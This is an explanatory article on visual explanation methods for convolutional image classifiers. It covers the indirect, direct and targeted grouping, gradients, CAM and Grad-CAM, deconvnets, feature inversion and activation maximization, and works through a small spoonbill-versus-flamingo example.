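# Indirect, direct and targeted explanations of convolutional networks

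## How a convolutional network turns an image into class scores

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each class on a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest score. The classic design is the convolutional neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose settings, called parameters, are learned from labelled images. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a lecture for Stanford's computer vision course, dates the dominance of these networks to roughly 2012–2020. Since 2021, transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, have largely replaced them. But many of the best-known methods for explaining a classifier's output began with convolutional networks and are easiest to follow there.

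Visual explanation methods try to show, in the form of a picture, why a classifier produced its scores. Most are post-hoc, meaning that they are applied to a trained network and leave its parameters fixed. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, contrasts them with ante-hoc methods, which build the explaining part into the network before or during training. Post-hoc methods require no retraining and cannot reduce the classifier's accuracy, because they leave the classifier unchanged. However, a post-hoc explanation may lack faithfulness, meaning that it may not match what the network computes, even if it looks plausible.

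Ghassan AlRegib and Mohit Prabhushankar of Georgia Tech sort these explanations into three groups. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) defines two of them, and the slides of a short course, *Visual Explainability in Machine Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2023), name the third. An indirect explanation shows a network's parameters or features, and the viewer must infer from them why the network produced an output. A direct explanation shows the image regions that led to the output. A targeted explanation answers a question about a class the asker has chosen, such as why the network chose "spoonbill" rather than "flamingo".

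### Filters, feature maps and pooling

To a computer, a colour image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, the filter, across this grid. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number underneath, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and stores the result. In the example that Li and colleagues use, the image measures 32×32 pixels and the filter 5×5. The filter covers all three colours at once, so each result is a sum of 75 products plus the bias. The filter fits into 28 positions across and 28 down, so the results form a 28×28 grid, called the filter's feature map. The numbers in it are called activations. Six filters produce six feature maps, and each filter in the next layer covers all six maps at once, as the first layer's filters covered all three colours. Each of these maps is called a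 channel.

For example, a 2×2 filter with weights [1, −1; 1, −1], where the semicolon separates the rows, gives 5 − 1 + 5 − 1 = 8 on the patch [5, 1; 5, 1], which is bright on the left and dark on the right. It gives 0 on an evenly lit patch and −8 on the mirror image of the first patch. A large positive activation therefore marks a place where the image resembles the filter. The network then usually applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the −8 becomes 0 in this filter's map. Without a nonlinear step between them, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear operation.

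The network learns its weights during training. According to Li and colleagues, first-layer filters often come to detect oriented edges or opposing colours. Deeper filters tend to respond to larger structures, such as eyes or letters. They can do so because each activation in a deep layer depends on a larger region of the image, called its receptive field. After L layers of filters that are K pixels wide and move one pixel at a time, the receptive field is 1 + L(K − 1) pixels wide. For 5×5 filters, that is 5 pixels after one layer and 9 after two.

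That growth is slow for a large photograph, so networks also shrink their maps along the way, for example by pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small block. With 2×2 blocks, a 4×4 map with the rows (1, 1, 2, 4), (5, 6, 7, 8), (3, 2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes [6, 8; 3, 4]. Max pooling has no parameters to learn. It discards the exact position of the maximum inside each block, but the blocks keep their arrangement, so an object that moves across the image also moves across the feature maps. Most heat maps, the coloured overlays that mark "important" regions, depend on this layout. A strong activation in the top left of a late feature map can be matched to the top left of the photograph only because the layers in between have preserved the arrangement.

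### From the last feature maps to class scores

The network has to turn its feature maps, which have a spatial layout, into a single score for each class. Commonly, global average pooling first replaces each of the last feature maps with the average of its cells. A linear layer then computes each class's raw score, or logit, as a weighted sum of these averages, with a separate set of weights for each class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, rebuilt several well-known networks to end this way, and dropped the bias terms from the final layer because they made little or no difference to accuracy.

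*Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper, lists the layer sizes of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The network's last convolutional block outputs 2,048 feature maps of 7×7 cells. Average pooling reduces each map to one number, and the linear layer uses about two million weights to turn these 2,048 numbers into 1,000 logits.

The running example has three feature maps, three classes and nine weights. Its input is a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird with a long, straight bill, in shallow water. AlRegib and Prabhushankar use the same bird, with the flamingo as its lookalike and the fox as a clearly different animal. Their illustration distinguishes the two birds by the flamingo's S-shaped neck, whereas this network uses a "straight beak" channel.

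| Channel | Feature map | Average | Spoonbill weight | Flamingo weight | Fox weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | [4, 0; 0, 0] | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Straight beak | [0, 2; 0, 0] | 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Water | [0, 0; 2, 2] | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each cell stands for one quarter of the photograph. The body is at the top left, the beak at the top right, and water runs along the bottom. (In a real network the receptive fields of neighbouring cells overlap heavily, so a cell never belongs to one patch of the image this cleanly.) With no biases, the logits are:

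- Spoonbill: 2×1 + 2×0.5 + 1×1 = 4
- Flamingo: 2×1 − 2×0.5 + 1×1 = 2
- Fox: −1×1 + 0×0.5 − 1×1 = −2

The network predicts the class with the largest logit, which here is "spoonbill". The two birds have identical weights for body and water, so only the beak channel separates them. Water raises the logits of both birds and lowers the fox's, although it isn't part of any animal. A user might want an explanation to reveal this kind of dependence.

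ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the activations are never negative. Evidence against a class therefore has to enter through a negative weight, as the straight beak does for the flamingo. The logits also don't depend on where in a map an activation occurs. If the beak's 2 moved from the top right to the bottom left of its map, the average would still be 0.5 and all three logits would stay the same. Any method for locating the evidence has to use the maps before they are averaged, or the image itself.

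Zhou and colleagues describe an average in words, but their formula sums the cells without dividing by their number, which confuses people when they compare implementations. The difference hardly matters in a trained network, since summing with weights a quarter of the size would give the same logits on a 2×2 map. But if the weights stay fixed, summing would make the logits here 16, 8 and −8.

### Softmax

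Logits have no fixed scale, and a 4 means nothing on its own. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For the spoonbill this gives

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e⁻²) = 54.60 / 62.12 = 0.879,

and the same calculation gives 0.119 for the flamingo and 0.002 for the fox.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would leave every probability unchanged. The ratio between any two classes' probabilities depends only on those two logits. Spoonbill's logit is 2 higher than flamingo's, so spoonbill is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. A class's probability can therefore rise without any new evidence for that class, because another class's logit has dropped. The probabilities must also sum to one over the listed classes, so the network would still divide all of its probability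 among spoonbill, flamingo and fox if it were given a photograph of a bicycle.

### Gradients

Many explanation methods also use the gradient, which is the change in an output divided by the small change that caused it in a number feeding into that output. Suppose the 2 in the beak map rises to 2.1. The map's average rises by 0.025, which is multiplied by the spoonbill weight of 2, so the spoonbill logit rises from 4 to 4.05. The gradient of the spoonbill logit with respect to that cell is therefore 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. The gradient is −0.5 for the flamingo logit and 0 for the fox logit.

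The other three cells of the beak map have the same gradients, even though their activations are zero, because averaging weights all positions equally. A gradient measures how a change in a cell's activation would affect a class score, so we need the activation itself to tell whether the feature is present there.

The gradient also depends on which output one differentiates. The gradient of the spoonbill's *probability* with respect to the same beak cell is only about 0.105, partly because the probability is already 0.879 and has little room left to grow. Part of that 0.105 comes from the flamingo logit going down. A method that starts from the logit rather than the probability keeps the other classes out of the calculation.

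Backpropagation computes gradients layer by layer, from the output back to the input. At each layer, it multiplies the incoming gradient by the layer's local gradient. One backward pass gives a gradient for every activation and every pixel. Training backpropagates from the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was, and uses the gradients with respect to the parameters to adjust them. A post-hoc method keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradients with respect to pixels or activations, which AlRegib and Prabhushankar call sensitivity.

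The gradient only describes the effect of small changes. At a ReLU, the local gradient is 1 if the input is positive and 0 if it is negative. A pixel that feeds only into ReLUs with negative inputs therefore gets a gradient of zero, even though a larger change to that pixel might make one of those inputs positive and change the scores substantially.

### Where the channel names come from

The channels in the running example are called "body", "straight beak" and "water" because a person wrote those labels into the table. A trained network's channels are only numbered, from 1 to 2,048, and someone has to find out what, if anything, each one stands for. Often a channel has no single meaning. AlRegib and Prabhushankar compare networks with decision trees, whose designers choose separate, readable features in advance. A neural network learns its features and the interactions between them at the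 same time, and the features end up entangled.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a channel in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, channel 1660, that responds strongly to pictures of both digital clocks and cauliflowers. To check whether a shared visual property explained both responses, they measured which channels of the preceding layer drove the response for each class. The two patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean the same pattern. This is only just under their cutoff of 0.5, so it would be weak evidence on its own. But they then split the channel in two by cutting the incoming connections that mattered mainly for one class or the other. One of the new channels responded to the clocks while barely reacting to the cauliflowers, and the other did the reverse.

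Such a channel is usually called polysemantic. Hesse and colleagues mention two possible causes. The network may store a feature as a mixture of several channels, so that no single channel corresponds to it. Or the network may have more features to store than channels, so that several features share a channel, which researchers call superposition. A polysemantic channel does not prove superposition, since the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that polysemantic units also occur in models with spare capacity.

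Suppose the small network's second channel responded to reeds as well as to straight beaks. Every activation, logit and probability above would stay the same, but a statement like "the network chose spoonbill because of the beak" might be false.

Newer networks have the problem too. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) studies mainly DINOv2, a vision transformer, and describes a trade-off among existing remedies. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as combinations of many more features, each rarely active. They can give cleaner units, but they only approximate the original activations. Classification accuracy fell from 84.3% to 77.6% with the plainest version and to about 82–83% with several later ones. DUNE instead divides a unit's incoming weights among several subunits whose activations add up exactly to the original, so accuracy does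 not change. A score for how well the images that most activate a unit belong together rose from 36.2 to 64.9. Bağcı and colleagues concede that this score is a stand-in for meaning, and they wrote the concept labels on the paper's example units by hand.

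## The three groups and how to choose between them

The grouping first had two categories, indirect and direct. The third, targeted, came later for methods that fit neither. In the 2022 paper, AlRegib and Prabhushankar review early explanation methods, which displayed a network's inner workings, for example by turning a filter's activations back into an image. They define an indirect explanation as a visualization that requires further deductions. For example, someone who learns from such a display that a filter responds to wheels still has to work out how that relates to the prediction.

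AlRegib and Prabhushankar define a direct explanation as a localization map. They base this definition on the work of Zhou and colleagues, who argued that a network trained only to name objects also learns to locate them.

Newer methods didn't fit either definition. Grad-CAM, which weights a network's last feature maps by their gradients, can draw a heat map for any class, even one that doesn't appear in the image. When the class is absent, the map can't be showing where it is. Contrast-CAM, a later variant, shows the contrast between two classes. The paper's summary table therefore has a third column, "targeted", for explanations that answer "contextually relevant questions". The paper defines this third group with little more than that phrase.

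### Defining the groups by the viewer

The 2023 course keeps the three names but defines them by what people have to know. Prabhushankar and AlRegib call an explanation indirect if the viewer must know about the network to interpret it. A direct explanation requires no knowledge of the network, the classes or the data. A targeted explanation also requires no knowledge of the network, but the person asking for it must know something about the classes or the data to choose a sensible class to ask about.

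The 2022 definitions depend on what the picture shows, whereas the 2023 definitions depend on who is looking at it. They usually give the same result, because a grid of activations means little to someone who doesn't know the network, but they classify Grad-CAM differently. The course's example of a direct explanation is a Grad-CAM heat map over a dog's face, which explains the prediction "bullmastiff" to a viewer who needs no special knowledge. The 2022 table lists Grad-CAM as targeted because the user can choose any class for it to explain. The labels differ because the table classifies the method as a whole, while the course classifies one use of it. Prabhushankar and AlRegib add that many targeted methods can also serve as direct ones with slight modifications.

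The 2023 definitions are more useful for choosing an explanation because they specify what the reader must contribute to understanding it. They also fit a common view of the field's purpose. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) counts any technical means of making AI understandable to people as explainable AI, and sets aside the philosophical question of what an explanation is.

The course is less clear about the intended audience. Prabhushankar and AlRegib first say that direct explanations are for the researchers and engineers who build the models, but in the closing lecture they say that direct explanations are for the general public. The general public fits the definition better, because someone who builds the model can also read an indirect explanation.

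### The child, the ornithologist and the fox

AlRegib and Prabhushankar illustrate the idea with three questions about one photograph of a spoonbill. A child asks "Why spoonbill?", and the heat map covers the bird's body and head. An ornithologist already knows that flamingos have the same body shape and colour, so this answer doesn't help her. She asks "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", and the heat map marks the neck, which lacks the flamingo's S-shape. A fox asks "Why spoonbill, rather than fox?", and the heat map marks every part of the bird.

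The small network from the previous section behaves similarly. Only the beak channel separates spoonbill from flamingo, but every channel contributes to the gap of 6 between the spoonbill and fox logits: 3 from the body, 2 from the water and 1 from the beak. A third of the gap therefore comes from the water rather than the bird.

In the course, Prabhushankar and AlRegib give each asker a different use for the answer. The child learns what a spoonbill looks like. The ornithologist assesses the network. The heat map doesn't mark the legs, so she concludes that the network hasn't learned how the two birds' legs differ. The fox comes to trust the network. According to the slides, more interaction produces more trust, but this is part of the illustration, not an experimental result. Research on this kind of interaction is fairly recent. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) reports that most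 earlier work on interactive explanations dealt with whole datasets, model weights or non-visual data, and sets out to study how end users work with interactive explanations of single images.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar call the three cases toy examples, though they made the heat maps with a real convolutional network, VGG-16. A heat map can mark the neck, but a person has to look at the marked area and supply the words "no S-shape". They concede that even the child must also recognize a flat beak and a round pink body in the highlighted regions. "No knowledge required" is therefore a slight exaggeration, and should be read as no knowledge of networks or of the listed classes.

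### Three kinds of question

The paper also sorts explanations by the question they answer. If P is the predicted class, the correlation question is "Why P?", the counterfactual question is "What if not P?", and the contrastive question is "Why P, rather than Q?" Q is a contrast class the asker chooses from those the network has learned.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar use a photograph of a bullmastiff and a cat to show that the answers differ:

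- "Why bullmastiff?" The heat map marks the dog's face.
- "What if the bullmastiff were not in the image?" The heat map marks the cat, which would then have decided the prediction.
- "Why bullmastiff, rather than boxer?" The heat map marks the bullmastiff's heavy jowls and also the cat, both of which count against "boxer".

They call all three kinds of explanation "observed" because the method only examines a decision the network has already made. They also argue that answering all three questions gives a "complete" explanation, a claim that depends on their own probabilistic definition of "complete".

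The questions don't match the groups one to one. In the paper's table, every indirect and direct method answers "Why P?", but so do three of the targeted methods. Only targeted methods answer the counterfactual and contrastive questions. By 2025 the questions had become the main way of organizing the material. *Inferential Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial by Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2025), arranges Grad-CAM and its variants by question and doesn't use the names of the three groups. It shows how much the answer to "Why P, rather than Q?" depends on Q. A spoonbill differs from a flamingo in lacking an S-shaped neck, from a crane in not having white feathers, and from a pig in the shape of its legs and neck.

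### Where the seventeen methods fall

The 2022 table classifies 17 methods, three as indirect, six as direct and eight as targeted. It lists one unnamed method under its inventors, Goyal and colleagues.

| Group | Method | What it does | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Deconvolution | Maps activations back to an image | Why P? |
| Indirect | Inverted representations | Reconstructs an image from a layer's activations | Why P? |
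| Indirect | Explanatory graph | Arranges the patterns that filters detect into a hierarchy | Why P? |
| Direct | Guided backpropagation | Traces positive gradients back to the pixels | Why P? |
| Direct | SmoothGrad | Averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image | Why P? |
| Direct | LIME | Fits a simple model to the outputs for altered images | Why P? |
| Direct | CAM | Weights the last feature maps by a class's weights | Why P? |
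| Direct | TCAV | Measures how a concept such as "striped" affects a class score | Why P? |
| Direct | RISE | Combines random masks according to the scores they leave | Why P? |
| Targeted | Grad-CAM | Weights the last feature maps by their gradients | Why P? |
| Targeted | Grad-CAM++ | Refines Grad-CAM's weights | Why P? |
| Targeted | Causal-CAM | Tries to separate an object's features from its context | Why P? |
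| Targeted | Counterfactual-CAM | Reverses the sign of Grad-CAM's gradients | What if not P? |
| Targeted | Goyal and colleagues | Swaps in part of another image to change the prediction | What if not P? |
| Targeted | CEM | Finds what must be present and what must be absent | Why P, rather than Q? |
| Targeted | Contrast-CAM | Backpropagates a loss between two classes | Why P, rather than Q? |
| Targeted | Contrastive Reasoning | Uses contrastive features to make predictions | Why P, rather than Q? |

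Some of these placements are debatable. TCAV, for example, produces a number for a concept, not a map of the image, so it doesn't meet the paper's own definition of a direct explanation.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar read the table as showing that indirect and direct explanations "have given way to" targeted ones. The evidence for this is thin. Three of the eight targeted methods (Causal-CAM, Contrast-CAM and Contrastive Reasoning) are their own, and RISE, a direct method, appeared in 2018, a year after Grad-CAM. In the closing lecture of the 2023 course, they ask whether the field should return to indirect explanations, particularly for generative AI. The NeurIPS tutorial *Explain AI Models* divides the field differently, into attribution to input features, to training examples and to a model's internal components. UC San Diego's *CVPR Tutorial* (2026) describes the field as fragmented.

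### What a method needs

The same table lists four further distinctions about how a method works. These determine whether someone can run the method at all.

An implicit method explains the network as it stands, while an explicit method changes the architecture or adds a separate component. Seven of the methods are explicit: the three indirect ones, plus LIME, CAM, TCAV and CEM. According to the course, changing the architecture may alter the network's decisions or its confidence. This is a concern for CAM, which requires a particular final layer, so some networks have to be rebuilt and retrained before it can be used. LIME avoids the problem because its additional model is separate from the classifier and only imitates it.

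White-box methods need access to the network's parameters, activations or gradients, while black-box methods need only its outputs and so also work on a classifier that someone else runs. Only LIME and RISE are black-box. This contradicts the course's statement that a direct explanation requires the model, its parameters and its training data.

Some methods change the input, which AlRegib and Prabhushankar call an intervention. SmoothGrad adds noise to the image, LIME and RISE hide parts of it, Goyal and colleagues replace parts of it, and CEM also changes it. The other 12 methods use the image as it is. According to the course, interventions may not be possible for biomedical images. Anyone can paste a grey square onto a digital scan, but no scanner produces such an image, so we may learn little about real patients from the network's response to it.

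The last distinction is whether a method uses gradients. According to the table, ten do: guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, CAM, TCAV and all the targeted methods except CEM and Goyal and colleagues' method. CAM is an odd entry, since it takes its weights directly from the final layer and needs no backpropagation. Gradients take little computation but are sensitive to noise.

These four distinctions are related. A gradient-based method is normally a white-box method, because backpropagation runs through the inside of the network. A black-box method has to change the input, because comparing outputs is the only way to get information from the network. But the distinctions also separate methods within the same group. Direct methods fall on both sides of all four, so we can't infer what access an explanation required from the fact that it is direct.

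### Choosing an explanation

Bennetot, Donadello and colleagues, in *A Practical Tutorial on Explainable AI Techniques*, state for each technique what it requires, what the user will learn and which tasks it suits. The three groups allow a similar check before anyone has picked a technique. It has four steps:

1. State the question in full. A question about what part of the network does across many images calls for an indirect explanation. "What in this image led to this output?" calls for a direct one. If the question names another class, or asks what the network would have predicted without the object, it calls for a targeted one.
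2. Consider what the reader knows. Someone who doesn't know the network can't do much with feature maps. Someone who doesn't know the classes can't choose a contrast class, although the person preparing the explanation could choose one for them, such as the class with the second-highest logit.
3. Establish what access there is to the model. With outputs alone, the choice narrows to methods that alter the image and compare the scores. If the gradients are available but nobody may change the architecture, the implicit white-box methods remain.
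4. Estimate the computation. Grad-CAM takes one forward and one backward pass. Sliding a 16-pixel square across a 224×224 image without overlaps takes 14 × 14 = 196 forward passes, plus one for the uncovered image, and a finer grid takes many more.

The question and the reader determine the group, and then access to the network and the available computation determine the method within it. Occasionally, limits on access or computation make it necessary to reconsider the question. For example, a classifier with 1,000 classes allows 999 contrastive questions about each image, so asking for a comparison with every other class is rarely a good choice.

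Suppose an engineer is debugging channel 1660 of the ResNet-50 that Hesse and colleagues examined, and doesn't yet know that it responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. She wants to know what the channel detects. She needs an indirect explanation, because her question concerns many images and no particular prediction, and she knows the network and has full access to it. She can run a large set of images through the network, record the channel's activations and display the patches that produced the highest values. This takes one forward pass per image, and the same run can record every other channel. A heat map for a single photograph of a clock wouldn't reveal that the channel also responds to cauliflowers. If she later wants to know why the network labelled a particular cauliflower "digital clock" rather than "cauliflower", she needs a targeted explanation, because that question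 is contrastive.

A clinician wants to know which part of one scan led a classifier to mark it as showing disease. He knows anatomy but not the network, and he isn't asking about an alternative diagnosis, so a direct explanation fits. If the hospital receives only scores from the vendor, RISE or a sliding square will work, but both need many forward passes and use unnatural test images. If the software gives access to gradients, Grad-CAM applied to the predicted class is much quicker and doesn't alter the scan. The table lists Grad-CAM as targeted, but here it serves as a direct explanation.

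The clinician should still be careful with the result. AlRegib and Prabhushankar show a COVID-19 patient's scan in which neither Grad-CAM nor Causal-CAM highlighted the affected region. Yet the network classified the scan correctly when they gave it only the highlighted parts, so they conclude that it had learned the wrong features. A heat map can therefore give the clinician a reason to doubt a correct result, and he would have to examine the scan himself either way.

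The ornithologist wants to know why the network chose "spoonbill" rather than "flamingo". She has named a contrast class and knows both birds well, so she needs a targeted explanation. If she has access to the gradients, she can use Contrast-CAM, which takes about as much computation as Grad-CAM. If she has access only to the outputs, she can't use any of the targeted methods in the table, but she can cover parts of the photograph and record both birds' scores each time. If covering the beak lowers the spoonbill score and raises the flamingo score, the beak helps to distinguish the two. Logits suit this comparison better than probabilities, which also depend on the other classes. The network must also have a class for the bird she asks about. If it has no "ibis" class, there is no ibis score to compare with the spoonbill's.

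## Indirect explanations: inspecting filters, activations and learned features

Engineers can investigate what a channel detects in several ways, from printing a filter's weights to optimizing a new image over hundreds of steps. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) distinguishes two common approaches. Dataset-centric methods run images through the network and look for the strongest responses, while network-centric methods use only the network's parameters. Both produce a picture of a feature, and the viewer has to work out what that feature contributed to a prediction.

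### Drawing the filters

A first-layer filter has one slice of weights for each colour, so a program can rescale the weights to the range of pixel values and draw the filter as a small colour picture. Prabhushankar and AlRegib show the 64 filters, each 11×11 pixels, from the first layer of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. They look like oriented edges, textures and blobs of colour. The 7×7 filters of ResNet-18, a later design, look much the same, so readers can learn little from these pictures about how one network differs from another.

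Inspecting filters and activations is more useful for finding faults. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found that AlexNet's first-layer filters detected very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. Pictures of the second layer also showed aliasing, false patterns that arose because the first-layer filters moved four pixels at a time and sampled the image too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and the step from four pixels to two, and the network classified images more accurately. They also noticed that a few first-layer filters came to dominate the rest during training, so they scaled down any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1.

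This kind of display stops working deeper in the network. A second-layer filter has one slice for every feature map below it, and those maps have no colours. In the course's example, the second layer has 20 filters with 16 slices each, giving 320 small grey pictures. A bright square in the ninth slice means a strong activation at that position in map 9 raises the filter's output. This information is only useful to someone who already knows what map 9 detects.

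### Collecting the strongest patches

The usual alternative to inspecting a channel's weights is to look at the images that activate it most. A program crops each image to the receptive field of the cell with the largest value in the channel's feature map. Prabhushankar and AlRegib show a channel in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that responds to wheels, which would be hard to guess from its weights.

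The crops get less precise with depth. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) lists the receptive field widths of a close copy of AlexNet: 11 pixels in the first convolutional layer, 51 in the second, 99 in the third, 131 in the fourth and 163 in the fifth. The input image is 227 pixels wide, so a fifth-layer patch can cover about half of its area, and the viewer has to guess which part of the patch mattered. Zeiler and Fergus give an example in which the nine patches that activate a channel most strongly seem to have nothing in common, because the channel responds to the grass in the background and not to the objects in front of it.

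### Neighbours in the last embedding

The activations just before the final linear layer form a list of numbers that describes the whole image, called its embedding. This list has 4,096 numbers in AlexNet and three in the small network, the channel averages (1, 0.5, 1). To see which images the network treats as similar, we can compute the embedding of every training image and find those closest to the embedding of a given photograph. In the course's example, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a dog shows a similar dog facing the other way. The two photographs have similar embeddings even though they are far apart when compared pixel by pixel.

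Suppose a photograph of a flamingo in the same water has the embedding (1, 0, 1), and a photograph of a spoonbill on dry ground has (1, 0.5, 0). The original spoonbill is 0.5 away from the flamingo and 1 away from the other spoonbill, so the flamingo comes first in its list of neighbours. Ordinary distance counts all three channels equally, but the classifier's weights for the two birds differ by 4 on the beak channel and are identical on the water channel. A list of neighbours can therefore give a misleading idea of what separates two classes.

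t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives an overview of a whole dataset by turning each image's embedding into a dot on a flat map. It converts the distances between embeddings into neighbour probabilities, which are high for close pairs and almost zero for distant ones. It then moves the dots by gradient descent until the neighbour probabilities on the map match the original ones as closely as possible. Images of the same class tend to form clusters, so an engineer might look for images in the wrong cluster, such as spoonbills among flamingos. But the method mainly preserves short distances, so the gap between two clusters is a poor measure of how different their embeddings are.

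### The deconvolutional network

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to show which structures inside a patch excite a channel. Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, runs the classifier's operations backwards, from a single activation to the pixels. The original deconvnet reuses the classifier's filters, so it needs no training, although the course slides describe it as a trained decoder.

The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass. The program then sets every activation in the chosen layer to zero except one, and performs three operations for each layer on the way down:

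1. **Unpooling.** During the forward pass, the program records the position of the maximum in each pooling block, which Zeiler and Fergus call a switch. On the way back, it puts the value in that position and fills the rest of the block with zeros. In the 4×4 pooling example from the first section, the 8 came from the second row and fourth column. Unpooling the 8 alone gives a 4×4 grid with an 8 in that position and 15 zeros.
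2. **Rectification.** A ReLU removes negative values, because the feature maps that the deconvnet is reconstructing are never negative.
3. **Filtering.** The program multiplies the filter's weights by the activation and adds the result to the layer below. For the filter [1, −1; 1, −1] and an activation of 8, this gives [8, −8; 8, −8]. The result is bright on the left and dark on the right, which is the pattern the filter detects. In practice, this is a convolution with the filter flipped vertically and horizontally, also called the transposed filter.

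Zeiler and Fergus displayed the projections of each channel's nine strongest activations next to the matching image patches. Second-layer channels responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer channels to textures such as mesh. Some fourth-layer channels responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and some fifth-layer channels to whole objects, such as keyboards, in a range of poses.

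These pictures are sharp partly because the switches record where the maxima lay in the particular photograph, so the projection keeps much of its layout. A sharp projection therefore does not prove that the channel itself stores a sharp pattern. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) reports that with average pooling, which has no maxima to record, the reconstruction had no discernible structure. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes the same difficulty in the higher layers of a network without max pooling.

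*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that a deconvnet computes the same thing as an ordinary gradient except at the ReLUs. This may be why Prabhushankar and AlRegib list deconvolution twice, as an indirect method for studying channels and as a direct one for explaining a class score.

### Feature inversion

A deconvnet follows one activation at a time. Mahendran and Vedaldi instead tested how much of a photograph they could recover from all of a layer's activations. Their method uses only the activations and some general assumptions about what images look like, without switches.

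Write Φ(x) for the activations that an image x produces in the chosen layer, and Φ₀ for those of the original photograph. The method looks for the image x that minimizes

E(x) = ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁R₁(x) + λ₂R₂(x).

The first term measures how far the new image's activations are from the original ones. The other two are regularizers, penalties that steer the search towards natural-looking images, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their strength. R₁ adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values (after subtracting the mean), which keeps any pixel from becoming extremely bright or dark. R₂, called total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels:

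R₂(x) = Σ [(difference from the pixel to the right)² + (difference from the pixel below)²]^(β/2).

The exponent β determines how strongly the penalty discourages abrupt changes in brightness. If the brightness has to rise by 10 along a row of pixels, it can do so in a single jump of 10 or in two steps of 5. With β = 1, the penalty is 10 either way, so abrupt changes aren't discouraged. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this left isolated spikes in the image. With β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the single jump and 50 for the two steps, so the spikes disappear but real edges become blurred.

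The search starts from random noise and uses gradient descent with momentum, which means that each step continues partly in the direction of the previous ones:

μ ← 0.9μ − η∇E(x), then x ← x + μ.

Here ∇E(x) is the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels, η is the step size and μ is the accumulated step.

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of their AlexNet copy for 100 photographs that it hadn't seen in training. They measured the distance between the reconstruction's activations and the original's, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs. The error rarely exceeded 20%, and it was 8.5% for the last layer, which outputs the 1,000 logits. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked like photographs, increasingly blurry for deeper layers. Those from the fully connected layers near the output contained recognizable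 parts in new arrangements. For example, the reconstruction of a flamingo photograph showed several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and sizes.

The small network shows how this can happen. Its embedding only stores averages, so a body map of [1, 1; 1, 1] is equivalent to [4, 0; 0, 0]. An inversion method could return four faint bodies instead of one strong one, and all three logits would be the same. (AlexNet has no global averaging step, but its last layers also lose much of the information about position.)

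The regularizer strongly affects how an inverted image looks. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the total-variation penalty 100 times weaker, the match at the last layer improved, with the error falling from 8.5% to 5.3%. Yet they report that with much weaker regularization the images barely resembled natural ones. They chose the penalty's strength partly by looking at the results, because they wanted images that people could interpret. An inverted image therefore looks natural mostly because of the method.

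Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images from a convolutional network's activations. It could recover an image's colours and rough contours from the higher layers and even from the predicted class probabilities. This suggests that the probabilities carry more information about the image than the name of the most likely class does. But the second network also learns what typical images look like, so some of the detail may come from its training data rather than the activations.

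### Activation maximization

Inversion needs a photograph to start from. Activation maximization needs only the network and a unit to study. It changes the pixels of an artificial image until the unit responds as strongly as possible, and the resulting picture is usually called a feature visualization. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and Simonyan and colleagues applied it to classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. For a class c, they looked for the image I that maximizes

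S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S(I) is the logit of class c and ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. In its simplest form, each step is

I ← I + η(∂S/∂I − 2λI).

The gradient ∂S/∂I changes the pixels to raise the logit, and the second part pulls them back towards zero. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros and added the average training image at the end. They also tried maximizing the class's probability, but this gave less distinct pictures. An optimizer can raise a probability by lowering the other classes' logits, without adding anything that resembles class c.

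We can work out the result by hand for a single filter, such as [1, −1; 1, −1], with λ = 0.1 and η = 1. The gradient of the activation is the filter itself, so starting from zero, the first three steps give 1, 1.8 and 2.44 times the filter. The image settles at 5 times the filter, where the penalty's gradient cancels the activation's. Without the penalty, it would grow without limit. Here activation maximization only reproduces the filter, but it also works for units in deeper layers, whose filters aren't readable. To visualize a whole channel, we maximize the average of its feature map instead of a logit.

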